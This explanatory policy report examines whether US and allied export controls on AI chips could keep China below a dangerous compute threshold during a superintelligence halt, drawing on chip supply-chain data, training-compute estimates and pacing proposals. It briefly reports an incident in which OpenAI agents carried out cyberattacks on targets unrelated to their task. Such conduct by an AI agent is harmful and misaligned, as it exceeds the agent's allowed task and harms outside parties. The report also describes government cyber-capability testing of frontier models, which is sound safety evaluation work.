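# Whether export controls alone could keep China below dangerous AI capability without its consent

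## Export controls, computing power and a halt on superintelligence

Export controls are rules that limit what firms may sell abroad, to whom, and for what use. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and to the machines that make those chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which build much of that machinery, introduced similar rules soon afterwards. The controls began as a way to compete militarily and technologically, but they also bear on a newer debate about whether governments should halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. A halt would seem to require the agreement of every state that could build such a system, and China is both a leading candidate to build one and the state most likely to refuse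 an American proposal to stop. This raises the question of whether the United States and its allies could keep China too short of hardware to build dangerous AI, even without its consent.

### What a halt would stop

A halt is an enforced stop, lasting years or longer, to the development of AI above a set level of capability. People could keep using existing models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the measures a halt would need. Governments would forbid training runs above a fixed amount of computation and gather all large clusters of AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor. They would track new chips from the factory to those data centers and restrict research that lets developers reach the same capability with less hardware. Each state would carry out these measures at home and let its rivals check that it had done so.

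Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a halt on superintelligence has to be worldwide. A catastrophic system threatens everyone, wherever it is built, and governments will probably not hold back for long unless they are confident that their rivals are holding back too. Barnett therefore envisions an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. Export controls might instead prevent China from training a dangerous model. The United States would then need no Chinese promise, provided it could be sure that China really lacked the hardware.

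How low the limit must sit depends on what makes a model dangerous. On Barnett's definition, a model qualifies if it meets any one of four criteria:

- it can cause catastrophic harm directly;
- it can substantially help to develop a system that causes such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it causes such harm;
- someone could modify it so that it helps to develop a system that does.

The first criterion alone would allow considerable further progress. The second allows much less, because a model that automates AI research may be harmless itself but quickly lead to one that is not. The last two matter because anyone who has a copy of a model can train it further, so the developer's safety training offers little protection. Barnett also concedes that nobody can yet measure where these thresholds lie, and that governments may discover only afterwards that they have crossed one. A limit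 on China would therefore need a safety margin.

### Why training takes thousands of chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". A developer trains the model by passing text and other data through it and adjusting the weights in small steps until the output improves. Running the trained model on a new request is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, which can mean either computing power or the stock of chips that supplies it. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

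Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> (a thousand trillion) FLOP a second. In a real training run, chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so 40 percent of that speed is a good result. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take one H100 nearly 8,000 years, ten thousand of them about nine and a half months, and a hundred thousand about a month. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so the speed of the links between them matters nearly as much as the speed of each chip.

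Barnett says a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading downloadable models fill about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no one has a method for proving to a rival that every copy is gone. For these reasons, Barnett would have a halt apply to training. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to monitor small clusters everywhere.

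Compute is also easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual three reasons, none of which applies to an idea in a research paper: training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can exclude a buyer from advanced chips, and rules can set thresholds in FLOP.

### Who makes an AI chip

The power to exclude a buyer comes from the structure of the supply chain, which begins with the chip designer. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, citing Stanford University figures, Nvidia accounted for 67 percent of the world's AI compute capacity at the end of 2025, Google for 18 percent and Amazon for 11 percent. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, had a small but growing share. These figures group chips by designer, so Nvidia's share includes its chips already in China. Nvidia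 is hard to displace partly because its chips are good and partly because AI engineers have spent years building software around them.

The three American designers own no chip factories. They send their designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others, and for the most advanced AI processors that firm is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States trail it. China's leading foundry is SMIC, which the state partly owns. A competitor cannot match TSMC just by spending money, because chipmaking involves hundreds of successive steps and a small error rate at each one ruins most of the output. Barnett notes that new chip manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

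A processor also needs memory that can keep up with it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor in the same package and feeds it data much faster than ordinary memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) leads China's effort to produce it. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) reported that, as of July 2025, most of the HBM in Huawei's AI processors was still foreign memory that Huawei's suppliers had bought or smuggled.

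Foundries and memory makers both depend on the firms that build their tools, above all for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of a much shorter wavelength than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method, so it prints finer patterns in fewer passes. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes EUV machines, which cost more than $100 million each. SMIC was due to receive its first in 2019, but the Dutch government blocked the sale under American pressure. Chinese firms have bought many DUV machines and can print finer patterns with them by using several passes per layer, though this takes longer and causes more defects. Other essential tools come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. American Action Forum estimates that the United States, Europe and Japan account for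 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment.

The last two steps, building servers and operating data centers, are much less exclusive. Server builders such as Foxconn and Quanta of Taiwan, or Dell and Supermicro of the United States, mount the finished chips in racks with power, cooling and network links. Chinese companies can do this work as well. Data center operators then install the racks and use them or rent them out. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the largest operators, but China also has a significant place at this stage. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI in the United States and China. America and its allies can withhold designs, manufacturing, memory and tools, but they have no comparable control over buildings, electricity or the chips that China already owns.

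### How an export control works

American controls on chips rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president power to control exports of "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that whether a seller needs a license depends on why the item is on the list and where it is going. The bureau announces in advance how it will treat license applications. It refuses nearly all of those under a "presumption of denial", which some lawyers regard as a ban in practice, while sellers have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case" review.

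Some restrictions depend on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's Entity List names foreign organizations whose activities the US government considers a threat, and sellers need a license to supply them even with goods that others may buy freely. Companies can reorganize to avoid the list. In 2020 Huawei, then on the list, sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium. The bureau never listed Honor, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the new company resumed licensing American technology. In September 2025 the bureau tried to close this gap with an "Affiliates Rule" covering any firm at least half owned by listed parties. Within weeks it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The bureau's *Extension of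 the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027.

A law that applied only within the United States would miss most AI chips, since TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to certain goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Every advanced foundry uses American tools, so the rule can cover a Taiwanese company's sale to a Chinese customer even if the chip never enters the United States. The bureau applied the rule to Huawei's chip suppliers in 2020 and later widened it to advanced computing chips and chipmaking tools. In testimony to Congress, McGuire (2025) judged this extraterritorial reach effective and urged the government to extend it where allied rules remain looser than American ones.

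The bureau uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, to decide which chips are powerful enough to control. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. Since October 2023, exporting a data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China has required a license. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them.

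Ansari points out that the controls depend on officials being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect its passage through third countries, and stop a barred customer from renting the same computing power online or assembling it from weaker chips. The controls themselves do not give officials those abilities.

### The rules since October 2022

The rules have changed almost every year, mostly toward greater strictness but with some large reversals:

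- **October 2022:** The bureau required licenses to sell China advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking tools. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips and fell just under the limits.
- **October 2023:** The bureau adopted the TPP measure, which caught the A800 and H800. It also began to require licenses for sales to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the chips were going, a requirement that it reaffirmed in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports.
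- **December 2024:** New controls from the Bureau of Industry and Security covered HBM and more chipmaking equipment, and the agency added 140 organizations to the Entity List.
- **January 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system in three tiers of countries, with a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
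- **January 2026:** The bureau moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China.
- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones and, Woodward and Rogoyski recount, switched the models off for everyone.
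- **November 2026:** A further rule restricted data centers abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, added license requirements for five countries, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Officials did not design these measures to bring about a halt. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the first controls by citing China's military build-up (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2022). A year later, it named weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance as the uses it wanted to prevent or limit, and cited the need for the United States to maintain its technological leadership (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The Congressional Research Service describes the aim as keeping the American lead while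 slowing China down.

The United States can keep a wide lead over China in AI capability while both countries advance. A halt without China's consent would need an absolute limit on what China can build. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which covers the H200, caps total shipments of an eligible chip to China at half the number shipped to customers in the United States. This protects an American lead reasonably well, but it does not set an absolute limit, because the permitted quantity rises whenever American firms buy more.

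Some of the controls could still serve the stricter purpose. The refusal to sell EUV machines, for instance, restricts China just as much whether American AI advances or stops. But so far, export controls have only caused delays. American Action Forum notes that Western export controls during the Cold War slowed their targets without preventing them from acquiring the technology, and advises policymakers to expect the same with China. AI Frontiers found in mid-2025 that the controls had left China a marginal producer of AI chips but had not seriously slowed the improvement of its models.

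## The case for a halt that does not need China

The argument that stricter export controls could make China's consent to a halt unnecessary has four premises:

1. Training a dangerous model takes a minimum amount of compute. This minimum is the danger threshold, and it depends on the methods of the day. The evidence on it comes from the sizes of past training runs and from the rate of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute.
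2. China cannot reach the danger threshold without American or allied suppliers. Estimates of China's existing stock of chips bear on this, along with evidence about smuggling, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the output of Chinese factories.
3. The United States and its allies can keep the controls in force for as long as the halt lasts. The evidence here is mostly political, such as how often governments have already loosened the rules and who bears the cost of them.
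4. China has no other route to a dangerous model. It might train a model of its own on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), steal a model's weights, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use.

All four have to stay true for the whole halt. China may be unable to reach a threshold in the first year but able to reach it by the fourth, because it has more chips or because training takes fewer of them. The argument also depends on the United States and its allies having stopped, which is a large but separate assumption.

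The premises about compute have serious support. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that a chip shortage should lead Chinese engineers to find fewer efficient methods, not more, because researchers find them by running experiments, which take compute. But the same paper attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models partly to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which copies the abilities of other models. Because China can still get chips and copy models in these ways, governments would still have to create the conditions that a halt without China requires.

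### A lead and a ceiling

Most arguments for export controls are about preserving America's lead in capability, but a halt without China's participation needs an absolute limit on what China can build.

Suppose American developers have 900 units of compute and Chinese developers have 100. In a race, the American side will probably stay ahead because it can train larger models and try more ideas. If the United States halts, China can still build a dangerous model that takes 60 units to train, but not one that takes 300. The ratio is 9 to 1 in both cases, so nobody can tell from it which case is real. China could also gain enough compute for the larger model while the ratio holds steady, as it would if both stocks tripled, to 2,700 and 300.

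A halt without China holds only while the largest training run that China can carry out stays below the danger threshold. This condition does not depend on how much compute the United States has.

Slow training is also less of a disadvantage after a halt. A country with a ninth of the chips can complete the same training run in nine times as long, provided the links between its chips are fast enough. A run that takes American developers one month would take Chinese developers nine. This delay keeps China behind in a race because the leader will have moved on to something larger by the time China finishes, but China can catch up despite the delay if the leader has stopped.

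China also does not have to divide its chips as American companies do. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with much less compute can therefore still train a comparable model, though it will run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly concludes that China's ability to train such a model depends on whether it can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. CSIS judged that China could match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. On current trends, though, a single frontier model would take millions of chips by 2030, which China would find much harder to assemble.

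A halt works against the export controls that are supposed to protect it. A chip shortage hurts China most while the frontier keeps rising, because each generation of models takes more compute than the last, and a halt stops that rise. In an earlier projection by the think tank CNAS, developers who cannot buy newer chips soon find frontier research too expensive, but the cost of training a model of any given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Part of that fall comes from better hardware, which the controls would keep from China, but the rest comes from better methods, which the controls would not block.

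### Slowing down within a lead

Nobody prominent appears to defend the full argument that the United States and its allies could halt while export controls alone kept China below the danger threshold. Those who come closest want to slow American AI down and think the lead over China is large enough to allow it.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much compute as China, which he equated with a lead of one or two years, or half to one generation of models. He was answering critics who said that safety laws would hand the race to China. Alexander estimated that the laws then under discussion would add 1 or 2 percent to the cost of a training run, so an American model that would have been 10 times the size of China's best would be about 9.8 times the size. He did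 not extend this reasoning to a halt, and noted that most people who discuss a complete pause want a mutual one and that even the campaign group Pause AI asks for a treaty that China would sign.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper is more ambitious about the lead. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, Washington has acted against smuggling, foreign data centers and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap growing. In the other, the loopholes remain and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Even in the first, which is the outcome Anthropic wants, China gets capabilities similar to those of the new American models of 2028 by 2029 or 2030. If one of those models were dangerous, a Chinese equivalent would follow within about two years. Anthropic writes of lowering China's "compute ceiling", but the benefit it expects is slower Chinese progress and a longer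 American lead, so the ceiling would keep rising.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned the lead into a budget for slowing down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, gives two reasons for doing so. AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, which could speed progress up beyond anyone's ability to control it. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The essay proposes three steps:

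- independent evaluators work inside each frontier company, with access like that of an employee;
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. He states in the essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

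The size of the lead limits how much time this plan can gain. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because Chinese projects could overtake them if they slowed any further. Export controls allow a longer slowdown by extending that lead. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the September essay proposes that Washington sell China neither powerful AI chips nor chipmaking equipment, and that it crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States is pursuing technological hegemony.

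Amodei, one of the best-known advocates of strict chip controls, does not think they make Chinese participation in a halt unnecessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. The essay instead proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. It also proposes that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, December 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China. Amodei is not a neutral judge of whether a halt is feasible, since it would cost Anthropic a great deal.

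*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by the research organization Forethought, makes the most detailed case that the United States can risk slowing down. Parrack defines pacing as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that companies use for it, while continuing to deploy AI. American research is only a few months ahead of China's, and Parrack thinks people worry too much about protecting that lead. The important advantage is compute, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China.

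Labs with more compute can do research faster because they can run more experiments and more AI systems that do research themselves, but the returns diminish. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead to improve safety and security, and then match China's research speed with a fraction of its compute. Alternatively, it could use twice as much compute on research as China does and extend its lead.

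The chips not used for research would be valuable too. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and China uses half a unit for research. If the United States matches that, it has 8.5 units left for running AI in the economy and the military, against China's half. This gives Parrack's figure of roughly 17 to 1.

Every step of this argument compares the United States with China. Under this argument, the United States keeps developing AI and is safe from China because it stays ahead. Even if Parrack's conclusion is entirely right, China could still cross the danger threshold a few years later.

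Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute in a single project while competing American companies could not. Pooling would shrink the 3.5-fold advantage, which compares one lab with one lab. By Parrack's figures, if China put half of all its compute into research, each leading American lab could match it with a small fraction of its own. This is a good answer for a country that wants to keep up, but it doesn't apply after a halt, when no American lab is trying to keep up and a pooled Chinese project only has to reach the threshold.

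Parrack also considers the objection that export controls might fail after the United States has slowed down. The ratio of American to Chinese compute is fragile. Astral Codex Ten, drawing on projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, reported that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Direct sales of advanced chips could cut the advantage to about twofold. A country that is pacing can respond to such a loss by moving more of its own chips into research, whereas one that has halted would have to end the halt.

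Copying is a problem for both policies. Parrack concedes that the American lead is largely an illusion if China can distill American models or steal their weights, and wants to use some of the time gained by pacing to secure the labs.

### Shutting countries out of the supply chain

The idea of using the chip supply chain against uncooperative countries is older than the debate about pacing. Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposed an international organization that would certify whether each country enforced agreed safety standards on its AI developers. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to them. The proposal concerned standards for civilian AI, not a halt, and used exclusion mainly to give governments a reason to join. A country cut off from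 new chips may still have enough old ones to do harm, which is a much smaller problem for an incentive scheme than for a halt.

Two essays from 2024 went further toward imposing limits on China. Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win decisively. Such a coalition could use its power to enforce restraint on AI. But in both plans that power comes from building better AI than China as fast as possible, so a coalition that halted would give up its main means of compelling anyone else to stop.

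More recent proposals would use pressure on China to obtain its agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, for example, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose threatening to throttle trade to bring China into a mutual deal on pacing, since they do not expect it to accept second place permanently.

### Stopping while a rival continues

Many American politicians reject even a pause. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. Some critics of the race agree. Bauschard thinks that Amodei has not shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous, but accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

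The usual reasoning is that a country that stops will lose some of its lead, and its government will face growing pressure to start again. A slowdown that begins too early also uses up slack it may need later, when its models are closer to being dangerous. An essay in Lawfare disputes part of this, calling it a fallacy that regulation at home must cede ground to China. Alexander's figures support the essay's view. But both replies are about regulation, and a law that adds 1 or 2 percent to the cost of training is very different from a law that forbids it.

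*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) is the most careful treatment of the problem. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and is more sympathetic to restraint than Amodei. The essay starts from a simple game between two countries. Each faces a 50 percent risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The numbers are illustrative, but with numbers like these the game can be what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each country does best by rushing if the other rushes and by holding back if the other holds back.

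In the game, a ceiling that kept China from rushing would let the United States hold back and get the 10 percent outcome without having to trust anyone. Export controls would then give governments the confidence in a rival's restraint that Barnett expects them to need. Without a ceiling, a country that wants to show restraint alone can either slow down for as long as it stays ahead, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", or drop out of the race and let others pass. Slowing down gains no more time than the length of the lead, while dropping out leaves control of the danger to whoever continues.

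Carlsmith also estimates how long a paused leader would stay ahead. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a country with 10 percent of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, because closing a tenfold gap takes just over three halvings. At Parrack's 9-to-1 ratio, catching up would take about 25 months. If the controls cut the rival to 1 percent of the leader's compute, it would take about four and a half years.

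These figures measure how long the follower takes to reach the point where the leader stopped. If the leader stops well short of the danger threshold, the follower needs longer to reach that threshold. If the follower's own stock of chips grows, it needs less time. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause reduces the number of people and chips devoted to AI, but notes that AI systems that do research could speed it up.

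Carlsmith describes a range of possible regimes for restraint, from one that a single country imposes on the rest of the world to one that every country joins freely. A practical advantage of imposing restraint is that a coalition need not show anything to a country it has shut out, whereas members of a joint regime might have to share technical secrets to judge which new models are safe to build. But imposed restraint concentrates power in the country or coalition that enforces it, and the risk of war rises as the methods become more coercive.

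Carlsmith's best guess is that a large coalition could be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI capable of ending the world. Pauses lasting decades look much more doubtful, mainly because algorithmic research is hard to detect. Even the estimate of a few years assumes that the coalition can verify what others are doing and tighten compute limits as methods improve. Export controls apply at the moment of sale. They don't give inspectors access to Chinese data centers, and they can't lower the limit by taking back chips that China already owns.

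## How much computing power a dangerous model needs and how much China has

Export controls can keep China from building a dangerous model only if training one takes more compute than China can already gather. Nobody knows either quantity exactly, but comparing them is much less speculative than it was a year ago. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed roughly how much compute its models take to train, and analysts have used satellite images to estimate the size of one of China's largest AI data centers.

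### Where the danger threshold could lie

The threshold depends on which capability governments consider too dangerous. Three candidates are expert hacking, the automation of AI research, and superintelligence itself.

American models can already hack at an expert level. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike most such tests, it has no weakness planted for the model to find, and its security design had passed a review. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) examined whether models could break in with their cyber safeguards disabled. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A real attack would be harder, because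 nobody was defending the simulated network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

Whether this makes GPT-6.2 Astra a dangerous model is a matter of judgment. A government might decide that better defenses can contain the damage, or that a cheap tool for breaking into well-built networks is already catastrophic in the wrong hands.

OpenAI has not said how much compute the model took to train. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, offer some indirect evidence. In 2025, AISI found that they trailed the frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months, and it found smaller gaps in later tests. Chinese developers therefore seem to have matched what American models could do a few months earlier, using the chips they had and perhaps the outputs of American models. AISI cautions that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match more recent jumps in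 ability.

The evidence on automated AI research is harder to interpret. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, got unusual access to Anthropic in October 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of it as open to several interpretations. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below half after accounting for growth in the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If the true share is even close to half, existing models already help substantially in building their successors. That would meet one of Barnett's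 criteria for a dangerous model if one of those successors can cause a catastrophe.

Automated research also needs compute after the model is finished. Tadepalli uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>, where *L* is research labor, human or artificial, and *C* is the compute available for experiments. With equal labor, a country with a tenth of the compute would progress about 35 percent as fast. If AI did all the labor, that country would also have fewer researchers, because AI researchers run on chips. With a tenth of both inputs, it would progress a tenth as fast. A chip shortage therefore slows research more when the research is automated, which strengthens the case for export controls, but it still only slows China down.

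There is no well-supported estimate of the compute needed for superintelligence. Researchers have tried to estimate the compute needed for a related milestone, "transformative" AI, which would profoundly change science and the economy. The *Direct Approach interactive model*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combined a range of possible compute requirements with projections of algorithmic progress, investment and hardware costs. With its default settings, the model assigned a high chance to transformative AI by 2050, but this forecast is too imprecise for a government to use in setting a compute limit.

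Once AI systems do AI research, they could also soon find ways to build superintelligence with much less compute. A cautious government would therefore have to stop China from automating AI research, rather than wait for a training run large enough to produce superintelligence directly.

### What Anthropic disclosed about its training runs

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret from competitors. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches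 a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold as high as 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can miss capable models. Anthropic had accepted that figure as a starting point for California's AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup>. McCandlish also said that reliance on the higher figure had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks, outside the scope of regulation. This seems to imply that a model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP was responsible, although Anthropic cannot see OpenAI's training records.

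The disclosure covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, may well have taken more computing power, and uses a figure of 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for Fable 5.0. Nesov guesses 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> for a larger model whose training Anthropic has put off until January 2027. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov had just lowered an earlier one because of Kaplan's statement.

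The other limit is that, IT之家 reports, Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a Chinese developer would need more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match a Claude model trained with just under that amount, at least until the developer learned the same methods.

On this evidence, reaching a danger threshold set at expert hacking or at substantial help with AI research would probably take between 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP with the methods of late 2026. Reaching one set at superintelligence could take far more.

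Some developers now doubt that FLOP is the right unit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies base common limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training begins. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it misses whatever a model learns in post-training. Loss has a more basic drawback for a halt without China, because only someone with access to the model can measure it. The United States can estimate from outside how many chips China has.

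### From operations to chips

An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 100 days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 29,000 H100s, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> needs about 2,900, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> needs about 290.

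Both assumptions in this calculation can be wrong by a factor of about two. Developers who train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can get up to twice as many operations out of an H100. A badly tuned cluster might reach only 20 percent of peak speed and need twice as many chips.

The international agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues (2025), on which the plan Barnett describes is based, sets a limit near the bottom of this range. It would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a hundredth of Kaplan's figure, and require monitoring of runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Anyone who owns a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so this threshold leaves a wide margin for cheating and for better training methods. Export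 controls alone can't come close to enforcing the limit on training runs, since they would have to keep every Chinese organization from assembling 290 good chips.

### China's stock and its largest clusters

Analysts express China's compute in H100-equivalents because its chips differ so much. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the usual method, which is to divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. This ratio doesn't account for memory, software or the links between chips, so it tends to overrate chips that are weak in those respects.

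The most useful estimate of China's total computing power comes from work on smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It describes the median as roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.3 million were not smuggled. If that 1.3 million is right, the range for smuggled chips puts the total between 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

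CSIS's count looks much larger, at 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025 even without smuggled ones, but it doesn't adjust for the chips' power. About 1.9 million of them were H20s and similar models, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. An H20 is about 15 percent as fast as an H100, so 1.9 million of them equal fewer than 300,000 H100s for training. Another 1.9 million were Huawei's Ascend chips, and most of the rest were A800s and H800s that Chinese companies had bought before the United States banned them.

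China's chip stock can also be estimated from demand. ChinaTalk estimated how much computing work Chinese users and developers need, then calculated how many chips it would take to supply it. The result depends heavily on the share of chips working at any given moment, which ChinaTalk assumes is 20 percent, with a plausible range of 10 to 30. Each percentage point shifts the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, which implies a central estimate of very roughly 3 to 4 million. If the share were 10 percent, China would have three times as many chips as it would at 30 percent. This method can therefore show little more than that 2 million is a reasonable order of magnitude.

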